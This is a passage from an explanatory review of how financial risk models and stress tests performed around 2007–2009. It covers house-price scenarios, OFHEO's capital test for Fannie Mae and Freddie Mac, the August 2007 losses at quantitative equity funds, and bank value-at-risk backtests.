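The worst-case forecasts depended on the price index. With the Case/Shiller index, which began in 1987, ρ (the share of a burst of growth that carries over to the next quarter) was 0.92, and even the 1-in-1,000 worst case showed little more than a flattening of prices. With an index that a federal housing regulator had compiled since 1975, adjusted for inflation, ρ was 0.53, and the 1-in-100 worst case for late 2008 was 2% below the actual level. The difference matters because prices were rising fast in 2005. After four quarters, 71% of a burst of growth remains with the higher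 ρ, but only 8% with the lower.

Löffler argues that a careful manager would have preferred the longer series. A standard statistical test could not rule out that growth in the Case/Shiller index would keep accelerating indefinitely, which makes no economic sense and should have prompted the manager to look for more data. Banks usually aim to survive all but the worst 0.1% of outcomes over a year, so a price level with a probability of more than 1% over three years was well within the range they claimed to prepare for. Löffler therefore blames managers for failing to use their models or to act on the results.

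This is persuasive about what banks could have done, but less so about how obvious it was, because two respectable indices gave opposite answers and we know only in hindsight which was more useful. Without the inflation adjustment, the 1-in-100 worst case ended slightly above the actual level. The Case/Shiller index also fell much more steeply after 2006 than the index that gave the warning.

Foote and colleagues write that, at the peak, economic theory gave researchers no clear prediction of where house prices were going. This doesn't contradict Löffler, whose argument holds even if a crash had only a small probability. Bank B had already given its meltdown scenario a 5% chance, well above the threshold at which banks said they prepared for a loss.

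Löffler also examined the scenario that the mortgage company Fannie Mae used internally. It assumed that house prices would fall 5% immediately and then grow along their long-term path. Within three years, prices in this scenario were higher than in Löffler's 3-in-100 worst case. Fannie Mae said it held enough capital for an AA credit rating, but Löffler estimated that the scenario justified only BB+, which is below investment grade.

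### The official test

Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them for investors. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. In 1992 Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise them and told it to set their required capital with a stress test, which calculates losses under a stated adverse scenario. This was the only US attempt to tie capital to a stress test until supervisors introduced such tests for large banks after the crisis.

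OFHEO needed almost a decade to design the test, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002. Three prominent economists wrote that year that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business.

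Each quarter, the test took the mortgages on the companies' books and projected them over ten years. In every future quarter a loan could default, be repaid early or continue. The probability of default was

P(default) = e^(*X*β_D) / (1 + e^(*X*β_D) + e^(*X*β_P)),

where *X* describes the loan, β_D holds the weights for default and β_P those for early repayment. The main inputs were the loan's age, its original loan-to-value ratio and the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. The test then set guarantee fees against the losses on defaulted loans and converted the result into a capital requirement.

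The law required OFHEO to base the credit scenario on the worst regional losses on record. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. House prices in the scenario followed that region's prices from 1984 to 1993 and fell by 11% from peak to trough, whereas national prices fell by almost 18% after 2006.

The timing of the fall in house prices also made the scenario milder. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they began to fall. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so prices in the scenario were rising when new borrowers were most at risk.

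OFHEO also never re-estimated the default model, which it had fitted to loans made from 1979 to 1997, while the test was in force. Frame and colleagues ran the published model on the actual paths of house prices and interest rates, and compared its predictions with actual defaults on the companies' loans. From 2002 to 2006, the model always predicted too few defaults, but the errors were fairly small. At the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years, and about 2% did. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times the prediction.

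### What an updated test would have shown

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data. This alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. The weight on the loan-to-value ratio changed most. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

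Another version included credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. It captured the rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007 but predicted too many from 2008. Unemployment and county prices accounted for most of the difference, while credit scores and documentation added little.

For each version, they calculated when the estimated loss would have exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the legal minimum capital for guarantees. They did this under OFHEO's scenario and again with actual house prices after 2006.

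| Default model | Loss exceeds 0.45%, OFHEO's scenario | Estimated loss at the takeover, OFHEO's scenario | Loss exceeds 0.45%, actual price path |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% | fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated quarterly | fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% | almost a year earlier than under OFHEO's scenario |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% | by the third quarter of 2006 |

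The published model produced its warning in the quarter the companies failed. Either re-estimating it or using the harsher scenario would have moved the warning three quarters earlier. Both changes together, with the added variables, would have given about two years' notice.

The column for actual prices has look-ahead leakage, because nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall. It shows how much the scenario's severity mattered, but not what OFHEO should have known. Frame and colleagues say that a scenario milder than the eventual crash doesn't prove that a test was badly designed, since a regulator could always choose a scenario so extreme that no company could afford to meet it. But they think it is fair to criticise OFHEO for having prices rise at the start of its scenario.

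Even the best version of the test found the companies well capitalised for most of the period before 2006, and implied that they could have survived the same crash with no capital at all had it come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the rule that the test counted only loans already on the books. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

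Including future loans in the stress test would have required OFHEO to guess how many the companies would buy and how risky they would be. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against it in 2002 because such guesses were "inherently speculative". But without future loans, the test's warnings came late. By 2007, a demand for much more capital could have forced the companies to cut their support for new mortgages and made the crisis worse.

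### Why OFHEO did not update the model

The 1992 law required OFHEO to make the test public and to specify it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation, weight and scenario in the Federal Register. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements and investors needed to be able to check them.

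Publishing the model made it hard to change. To alter it, OFHEO had to propose a new rule, invite comments, clear the rule with other agencies and publish everything again. The companies could calculate in advance what a change would cost them, and they had the means to resist it. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. Frame and colleagues argue that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. The companies also had little reason to build better models of their own, and could take on risks that the published model measured badly.

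This explanation is plausible, but Frame and colleagues infer it from OFHEO's incentives and cite no record of a decision against updating. The law did not forbid changes, and OFHEO issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006. The duty to publish probably discouraged updates mainly because the agency was weak. A stronger supervisor could have announced at the outset that it would re-estimate the weights every year using a published method.

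### Changed lending or unexpected prices

Rajan and colleagues argued that default models failed because securitization had changed how lenders screened borrowers. Gerardi and colleagues put most of the blame on the fall in house prices. Part of their evidence is a model fitted to the recorded features of loans from 1999 to 2004, without house prices. It predicted that 4.6% of those loans, and about the same share of loans from 2005 and 2006, would default within a year, but 9.3% of the later loans did. The later loans were riskier in some respects, such as smaller down payments, but average credit scores had risen.

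This shows that recorded changes in lending can't explain the increase, but it doesn't rule out the unrecorded changes that Rajan and colleagues had in mind. The test with actual house prices has a similar limit. Its models used data up to 2004, so they already reflected some of the effect of any earlier decline in screening, unlike the model that Rajan and colleagues froze in 2000.

The two causes may also have worked together. Suppose that carefully screened borrowers default at a rate of 5% when prices rise and 10% when they fall, and that poorly screened borrowers default at 6% and 20%. If screening weakens and prices then fall, the default rate rises by 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. The fall in prices alone would have added five points, and weaker screening alone would have added one. The other nine arise only when both happen, so no calculation can assign them to one cause.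 In this example, a backtest on a period of rising prices would barely detect the weaker screening.

The OFHEO results are also inconclusive. The published model failed even with the actual path of house prices, so an unexpected price path can't be the whole explanation. But the fourfold increase in the relative risk of loans with small down payments could mean either that borrowers had changed or that the older data contained too few price falls to show how risky such loans had always been. Frame and colleagues found only modest changes in the recorded quality of the companies' loans, which slightly favours the second explanation.

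Gerardi and colleagues acknowledged that their models often predicted too few defaults. They wrote that no research had separated an unobserved decline in lending standards from a mistake in how the models represented the effect of prices. The later studies by Foote and colleagues and by Frame and colleagues are not fully independent checks, because Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen co-wrote all three papers.

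The fall in house prices most likely explains why defaults rose so sharply after 2005 and why they rose across the whole market. Changes in lending better explain part of the frozen subprime model's earlier errors. They probably also made the fall in prices more damaging, though nobody has measured by how much.

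## Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

The credit losses of 2007 also reached investors who held no mortgages. In the week of 6 August, several hedge funds that pick shares by computer model made the largest losses in their history. Press reports put their losses since the start of the month at 5% to 30%. The heavy losses began on 7 August and continued on 8 August, although the US stock market rose on both days.

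Many of these funds were market-neutral, meaning that they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly. To sell short, a fund borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, so it gains if their price falls. If the whole market drops by 5%, the fund's losses on the shares it bought and its gains on those it sold short roughly cancel out.

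Because hedge funds keep their positions secret, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a simple market-neutral strategy on public prices to gauge what happened to real funds.

### Buying losers and selling winners

Every day, the simulated strategy buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With *N* stocks, the amount it holds in stock *i* is

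*w*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) × (*R*ᵢ − *R*ₘ),

where *R*ᵢ is the stock's return yesterday and *R*ₘ is the average return of all the stocks. A negative amount is a short position.

Suppose there are three stocks, and yesterday A rose 5%, B did not move and C fell 2%. The average return was 1%, so the weights are −1.33% for A, +0.33% for B and +1% for C. Only the proportions matter, so a fund that holds $100 on each side shorts $100 of A and buys $25 of B and $75 of C. It buys B because B did worse than the average.

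If A then falls by 1% and C rises by 2%, the fund makes $1.00 + $1.50 = $2.50. US rules required most investors to put up at least $100 of capital for these positions, so the return is 2.5%. If yesterday's moves continue instead, with A up 2% and C down 2%, the fund loses $3.50.

The strategy makes money when prices move too far and then reverse. An investor in a hurry to sell may push a stock's price down too far, and the fund profits by buying the stock and holding it for a day. The fund acts much like a market-maker, a dealer who earns a margin by trading with anyone who wants to buy or sell immediately. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction for several days, as they may while someone sells a very large portfolio.

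Khandani and Lo applied the rule to US common stocks priced between $5 and $2,000, from January 1995 to August 2007. The rule came from research published in 1990, so they did not find it by trying many rules on these data, which is a common way to inflate a backtest.

The table includes the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Khandani and Lo set the risk-free rate at zero and multiplied the daily ratio by √250 to annualize it. The last column shows the leverage needed to earn the same average return as in 1998. Leverage here is the combined size of the long and short positions divided by the fund's capital, so the example above has leverage of 2 to 1.

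| Year | Average daily return | Standard deviation of daily returns | Sharpe ratio | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 0.40% | 53.9 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 0.84% | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 1.68% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 0.54% | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 0.52% | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 0.72% | 2.8 | 9.0 |

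No fund could have earned the early returns. The simulation ignores trading costs, and its daily return of 1.38% adds up to 345% over a year of 250 trading days. In 1995 the strategy would have had to adjust positions in 4,781 stocks every day, and most of its profit came from the smallest companies, whose shares cost the most to trade. The smallest price step on most exchanges was then 12.5 cents, about 0.6% of the average share price. A fund that paid half a step on each trade and replaced its whole portfolio daily would have spent about 1.2% of its capital a day, nearly the entire return.

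Khandani and Lo reply that such a strategy tends to earn the gap between buying and selling prices, as a market-maker does. They think the Sharpe ratios are somewhat inflated, but probably not tenfold. The inflation matters little for their purpose, because they compare the strategy with its own past and do not recommend it as an investment.

### Three days of losses and a rebound

| Date in August 2007 | Return | Return at 8 to 1 leverage |
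|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy's losses from Tuesday to Thursday add up to 6.85%. In 2006 its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%. If daily returns are independent, the standard deviation over three days is 0.52% × √3 = 0.90%, so the loss was 6.85 / 0.90 = 7.6 standard deviations. Friday's gain was 11.4 times the daily standard deviation.

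Khandani and Lo chose leverage of 8 to 1 because a fund would have needed about that much in 2006 to match its 1998 return. At that leverage, a fund with $100 on each side has $25 of capital, so every gain and loss is four times as large relative to capital. The three daily losses add up to 27%, or 25% with compounding. Leverage does not change the number of standard deviations, because it also multiplies the usual daily swings by four. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!*, used the compounded loss and got 7 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a loss that large is about 1.3 in a trillion.

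A fund leveraged 8 to 1 that kept all its positions would have ended the week down about 5.5% with compounding. One that halved them on Thursday night would have lost about 15%, because it would have missed half of Friday's rebound. Many funds cut their positions before Friday, and some had to because they had reached limits set by their lenders.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo believe the losses began when one or more large market-neutral portfolios were closed in a hurry.

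1. A fund or bank trading desk that held both mortgage securities and shares lost money on the mortgages in July. It needed cash or wanted less risk, and shares were the easiest thing to sell. Funds usually finish valuing their portfolios a few business days after the end of the month, which fits a start in early August.
2. To close its market-neutral portfolio, it sold the shares it owned and bought back the ones it had shorted. The first group fell in price and the second rose.
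3. Other funds lost money because they held similar positions. They had studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial risk software.
4. These funds cut their own positions on 8 and 9 August, which pushed prices further in the same direction.
5. By Friday the selling had run its course. Prices moved back, perhaps with help from new investors who had noticed the bargains.

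The rebound is the best evidence for this account. If the strategy had stopped working for a lasting economic reason, there would have been no reason for prices to return to their earlier levels within days. The stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, which also suggests that the sellers held short positions as well as long ones. The simulated losses were largest among companies of intermediate size, where large funds could both find profits and trade in volume.

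The quality of the trading rule hardly matters in this account. Khandani and Lo imagine that many funds buy shares with odd serial numbers and short those with even ones. The rule is worthless, but if one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others will lose money.

### Why a backtest could not show the danger

Like other trading backtests, the simulation assumes that its own trades don't move prices. It also can't show how many other investors hold the same positions today, because a price history doesn't record that.

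Suppose each fund that closes its portfolio costs the remaining holders of the same positions 0.5%, before extra leverage. The damage is small if one fund leaves, but if twenty leave, a fund that stays invested throughout loses about 10%, or 40% of its capital at 8 to 1 leverage. The price history before the first sale could be identical in both cases.

Crowding can make a strategy look safer. Funds that buy losers and sell winners dampen price swings, which lowers the measured volatility that managers and lenders use to decide how much leverage is prudent. The strategy's standard deviation fell from 1.68% in 2000 to 0.52% in 2006, while the leverage needed to match the 1998 return tripled. Rothman, an investment-bank analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo, wrote that risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". This resembles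 the Lucas critique, because by using their models, the funds changed the market the models described.

A stress test in early 2007 that replayed the crisis of August 1998 would not have revealed the danger either. Russia defaulted on its bonds that month, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) suffered losses that nearly destroyed it. The cause was much the same as in 2007, when investors who had borrowed heavily all had to sell at once. Yet when Khandani and Lo ran their strategy on data from August 1998, they found "not a single sign of stress".

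They suggest three reasons for the difference. In 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and shares, so losses on bonds led to fewer sales of shares. Less money was invested in market-neutral strategies, and the funds probably used less leverage. All three reasons depend on who held which positions and how much they had borrowed, which the strategy's own returns do not show.

Löffler found that a longer price history would have helped a bank prepare for the fall in house prices. Lo and Mueller point out that more history would have been little help to the quantitative equity funds, because so many funds had never held similar positions in the earlier data.

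### Whether falling returns were a warning

The strategy's average return fell by about 90% between 1995 and 2007. Over the same period, hedge funds in the two most relevant categories of a commercial database grew to manage more than $160 billion. A manager could have concluded from these two trends that too many people were making the same trades.

But the decline also had harmless explanations, such as cheaper trading and calmer markets. Nor could a manager have used it to decide when to quit. The return had already dropped by two thirds by 1999, and a manager who quit then would have given up eight more years of simulated profits. The return even recovered for a while, from 0.21% in 2003 to 0.37% in 2004.

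The decline was more useful as a guide to leverage. To earn what it had earned in 1998, a fund in 2006 needed positions almost four times as large, so the same bad week would cost it almost four times as much. A manager could have worked this out without predicting when an unwind would happen. Acting on it was harder, because a fund that cut its leverage while its rivals did not would have reported lower returns than they did. Khandani and Lo doubt that an agreement among funds to borrow less would have lasted, since each would have gained by breaking it.

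### Evidence from individual trades

Khandani and Lo circulated a second study of the episode, with the same main title, in 2008 and published it in 2011. They used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 US stocks from July to September 2007.

They first simulated five portfolios based on well-known ways of ranking stocks. Three of the rankings compared share price with book value, earnings or cash flow, and two used recent trends in share price or earnings. Each portfolio bought the top tenth of stocks and shorted the bottom tenth. If funds were closing portfolios like these, trading should have increased most in the stocks at either end of the rankings, and from late July it did. In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading volume between stocks, after staying well below that level in the first half of the year.

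The timing of price moves suggested a short burst of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. The serious trouble therefore seems to have started on 6 August, a day before the daily simulation showed its first heavy loss.

Khandani and Lo also simulated a market-maker who bought the worst-performing tenth of stocks every five minutes and shorted the best. On 8 August this trader lost an average of 0.19% per five-minute period, about 12 times the standard deviation for July. They infer that real market-makers, especially hedge funds with no duty to keep trading, had withdrawn their money. This is plausible, but heavier selling would also have caused such losses, and the simulation can't easily distinguish the two explanations. Traders who stayed in the market could have profited, since positions that the daily strategy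 opened on 8 August earned 8.2% over the next five days without extra leverage.

The trading records did contain one early sign. Khandani and Lo estimated how far a trade of a given size moved prices, and by 26 July, 12 days before the worst losses began, their measure was about 50% higher than on 2 July. They calculate that a $5,000 trade then moved prices as much as a $353,000 trade had at the start of the month, though that comparison depends heavily on their choice of a logarithmic equation. A manager who watched only profits would have missed the rise, because the simulated market-maker earned more in late July, when sellers were paying more to trade quickly.

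All of this evidence is indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, borrowing or trading records, and they call their conclusions tentative. They can't tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to reduce its risk, unaware of how many others held the same shares. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but they later decided that even those people may not have seen the whole picture. The case for a temporary burst of selling is strong, but the link to mortgage losses is still a reasonable guess.

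### What "25 standard deviations" means

Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund reportedly lost more than 30% of its value that week. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, presented the losses as extraordinary bad luck, saying that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how unlikely a 25-standard-deviation loss would be if daily returns followed a normal distribution.

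| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 2 | once in 44 trading days |
| 3 | once in 3 years |
| 5 | once in 14,000 years |
| 7 | once in 3 billion years |
| 25 | once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

Commentators had written that such a day should come once in 100,000 years, but it should be far rarer than that. Even a loss of 8 standard deviations would be expected less than once in the time since the Big Bang.

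The model was evidently wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, by Taleb (2020), makes this argument with Bayes' rule, after partners at LTCM described the fund's 1998 losses as a 10-standard-deviation event. Suppose a risk manager is 99.9999% sure that returns are normally distributed, and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme days are more common. If that distribution is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice, a 25-standard-deviation loss occurs about once in 300 years. After one such loss, the odds against the normal model are more than 10¹²⁶ to 1.

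Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as an excuse because they think even a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher would make no practical difference. That is true of their example, but the *t* distribution raises the probability by far more. Fat tails still can't explain several such days in a row if the days are independent, because two in a row would occur about once in 22 million years. Another possible explanation, from Khandani and Lo, is that the standard deviation itself changes and sometimes jumps.

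The simulated strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations when measured against 2006, but only 2.4 when measured against 2000, when daily returns varied more than three times as much. A normal distribution would produce a 2.4-standard-deviation loss in about one three-day period in a hundred. But the strategy's volatility had been low since 2003, so a manager who was still using the 2000 volatility figure in July 2007 would have had to hold much smaller positions than rivals for years.

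## Value-at-risk backtests from 1996 to 2009

Like the quantitative funds, large banks had to decide how much weight to give calm recent years when estimating the next day's risk. But the banks also had to pass an official backtest. From the end of 1998, supervisors counted the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its VaR, and required banks with too many of these exceptions to hold more capital. The large US banks that researchers have studied had almost no exceptions before the summer of 2007 and far too many afterwards.

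### The 1996 rule

The test comes from the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), part of a package that let banks use their own VaR models to set capital for trading losses. The capital requirement was a multiple of the bank's ten-day VaR at 99%. This gave banks a reason to report a low VaR, so the Committee made the multiple depend on the model's backtest record.

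Each quarter, a bank compared its last 250 or so daily trading results with its one-day VaR for the same days and counted the exceptions, the days when it lost more than its VaR. The Basel Committee chose one-day figures because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 |
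| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor would normally raise the multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was meant to be automatic, and the bank had to start improving its model at once.

The Committee knew that 250 days were too few to separate good models from bad ones reliably. If *p* is the true probability of an exception and days are independent, the probability of *k* exceptions is

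P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The Committee's calculations give these chances of landing in each zone:

| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

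A correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the exception rate it should have still has four or fewer about 44% of the time. With a higher cut-off, fewer correct models would fail but more inaccurate ones would pass, which is why the Committee used three zones.

A longer record would help. With 1,000 days of results and a cut-off of 15 exceptions, a supervisor would wrongly fail about 8% of correct models and wrongly pass about 10% of models with a 2% exception rate. But the supervisor would have to wait four years for the data, and markets could change in the meantime.

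The largest penalty was also modest. It raised the multiplier from 3 to 4, which increased required capital by a third, enough to offset a VaR that was a quarter too low. If volatility tripled and VaR didn't change, VaR would be two thirds too low, and the penalty would not make up the difference.

Fee income could hide exceptions. If a bank's VaR is $10 million and it earns $3 million a day in fees, a $12 million loss on its positions appears as a $9 million trading loss, and the backtest records no exception. The Basle Committee urged banks to run a second test on hypothetical results, which exclude fees and hold the previous evening's positions fixed. It let national supervisors decide how much weight to give each test.

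The Committee also foresaw that in a "major regime shift" even an accurate model could produce many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. It wrote that a supervisor might then simply tell the bank to update its model quickly, but it wanted supervisors to make this allowance only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The choice is hard because a higher multiplier would require more capital from a bank that has just lost money, while leniency would excuse the model when the bank most needs the capital.

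### Tests of frequency and clustering

Researchers use more formal tests. The Kupiec test, named after the economist Paul Kupiec, checks whether exceptions occur at the promised rate. For *k* exceptions in *T* days, the likelihood of the record is

L(*q*) = (1 − *q*)ᵀ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

if the true exception rate is *q*. The test compares the likelihood at 1% with the likelihood at the observed rate:

LR = −2 ln[L(0.01) / L(*k*/*T*)].

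In a large sample, a correct model produces a test statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Over 250 days, a model with six exceptions scores 3.6 and passes, while one with seven scores 5.5 and fails. A model can also fail by having too few exceptions over a long period.

The Kupiec test does not account for when exceptions occur. A bank can survive five exceptions spread over a year more easily than five in one week, and a cluster suggests that the model adjusts too slowly to changes in the market. Peter Christoffersen's test compares the probability of an exception after a day without one with the probability after a day with one. If exceptions are independent, the two probabilities are equal.

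A bank with five exceptions in 250 days, all on consecutive days, passes the Kupiec test with a statistic of 2.0, below the limit of 3.84. But an exception followed only one of its 244 ordinary days and four of its five exceptions, so it fails the Christoffersen test with a statistic of 31, far above the same limit.

This test compares each day only with the day before. If the five exceptions fell on alternate days within two weeks, the statistic would be about 0.2 and the bank would pass. A later version by Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier uses the gaps between exceptions instead. If exceptions are independent, the chance of another one is the same however long ago the last one occurred. If they cluster, the chance is highest soon after an exception, which produces many short gaps and a few very long ones.

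### How quickly the models adjust

Historical simulation estimates VaR by applying past market moves to today's positions. If *x*ₜ stands for the positions held tonight and *f*ₛ for the market moves on past day *s*, the bank calculates the profit or loss *r*(*x*ₜ, *f*ₛ) for each of the last *L* days. The VaR is

VaRₜ₊₁ = −Q₁%{*r*(*x*ₜ, *f*ₜ₋*ʟ*₊₁), …, *r*(*x*ₜ, *f*ₜ)},

where Q₁% is the value below which 1% of the results fall. With a window of 500 days, that is roughly the fifth-worst loss. The method suits large banks, whose positions may depend on several thousand prices and interest rates. Each past day already contains the way all of these moved together, so the bank doesn't have to model it.

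A GARCH model forecasts volatility from its own recent level and the latest shock:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = *b*₀ + *b*₁σ²ₜ + *b*₂ε²ₜ.

Here σₜ is the volatility forecast for day *t*, ε is the day's return minus its expected value, and the *b*'s are weights estimated from past data. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 × σₜ₊₁.

Suppose daily returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1%, which triples overnight to 3%. The 99% VaR from the calm period is 2.33%. That is now only 0.78 standard deviations, so losses exceed it on about 22% of days.

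Historical simulation adjusts only as new losses enter the worst 1% of the window. At first, most of the five worst losses still come from the calm period. After 100 turbulent days, all five come from the turbulent period, but the VaR is then the fifth-worst loss of those 100 days, which new losses exceed about 5% of the time. The table compares this with a GARCH model whose weights are *b*₀ = 0.02, *b*₁ = 0.90 and *b*₂ = 0.08, with returns in percent. The figures are approximate and assume new shocks of average size.

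| Turbulent days so far | Chance of an exception, historical simulation | Chance of an exception, GARCH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% |
| 25 | 17% | 2% |
| 50 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 250 | 2% | 1.7% |

Historical simulation produces about 16 exceptions in the first 250 days, compared with two or three for a correct model. Half of the 16 come in the first 50 days. The GARCH model makes most of its adjustment within two weeks, but its volatility forecast settles at 2.7% rather than 3% because the weights from the calm period keep pulling it towards the old average. It stays there until the bank re-estimates the weights.

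Because GARCH responds quickly to losses, it can overstate risk after a one-off loss. A single loss of 10% in an otherwise calm market triples the next day's VaR. In historical simulation, that loss adds one entry to the list of worst losses and barely changes the fifth-worst.

### Five US banks before and during the crisis

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) provides the best evidence on how banks' own models performed. It uses the daily trading results and one-day 99% VaRs that five large, unnamed US banks reported to the Federal Reserve. Three used standard historical simulation, one scaled it to give recent volatility more influence, and one simulated returns from a fitted distribution. Their data windows covered one to five years. Some banks added new market data daily and others only once a quarter.

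O'Brien and Szerszen date the crisis from June 2007. They also fitted benchmark models to a rolling two-year window of each bank's past profits and losses, forecasting one day ahead. The table shows how often losses exceeded the VaR. Bank 5's pre-crisis figure covers only 2005 to May 2007.

| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before the crisis | Bank's own VaR, crisis | Historical simulation benchmark, crisis | GARCH benchmark, crisis |
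|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaRs looked very cautious. At the four banks with longer records, the average VaR was 1.8 to 3.5 times the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. The gap was partly due to fees and interest, which the reported results included but the VaRs didn't.

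Fee income may explain most of the amount by which the banks' VaRs appeared too high. The Basle Committee had mentioned a crude correction for it: subtracting a bank's average daily profit from its results. Applying this to the published averages leaves the four banks' VaRs only 8% to 27% too high. The correction is probably too large, since some of the average profit came from trading. Still, the banks had much less protection against a rise in volatility than their near-perfect records suggested.

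At banks 1 and 3, the standard deviation of daily results then roughly tripled. The historical simulation example above implies an exception rate of about 4.6% over the first 400 days after such an increase, roughly June 2007 to the end of 2008. The actual rates were close, at 4.0% and 3.4%. Slow adjustment to higher volatility is enough to explain failures of about this size at these two banks.

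Banks 2 and 4 did much worse. Their VaRs stayed in a narrow range while losses grew. On average, VaR was 8% of the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days at Bank 2, and 30% at Bank 4. At the other three banks, the figure was between 53% and 78%. One of Bank 2's losses exceeded its VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis.

The banks' VaRs moved too slowly. During the crisis, swings lasting less than three months accounted for between 80% and 98% of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in the VaRs. The average VaR rose slowly over many months and began to rise quickly only in late 2008.

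Exceptions clustered clearly at banks 1, 4 and 5. The evidence of clustering was weak at bank 3, and the tests found none within the crisis at bank 2, probably because its VaR was too low throughout. Over the whole sample, O'Brien and Szerszen strongly reject the hypothesis that exceptions were independent at every bank, because almost all of them came after May 2007.

In the same whole-sample tests, all but one of the banks passed the frequency test. A bank can pass this test even if its VaR is too high in calm years and too low in a crisis, because the errors offset each other. For example, a bank with one exception in 1,200 calm days and 14 in 400 crisis days has an overall exception rate of 0.94%, close to the 1% expected of a 99% model.

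Supervisors had seen this pattern before. In 2002, five years before the crisis, O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz published a study of six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. They found that the banks' VaRs were generally too cautious, with clusters of exceptions after Russia's default in August 1998, and that a simple GARCH model fitted to a bank's profits and losses was at least as accurate as the bank's own VaR.

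### Why GARCH did better but still fell short

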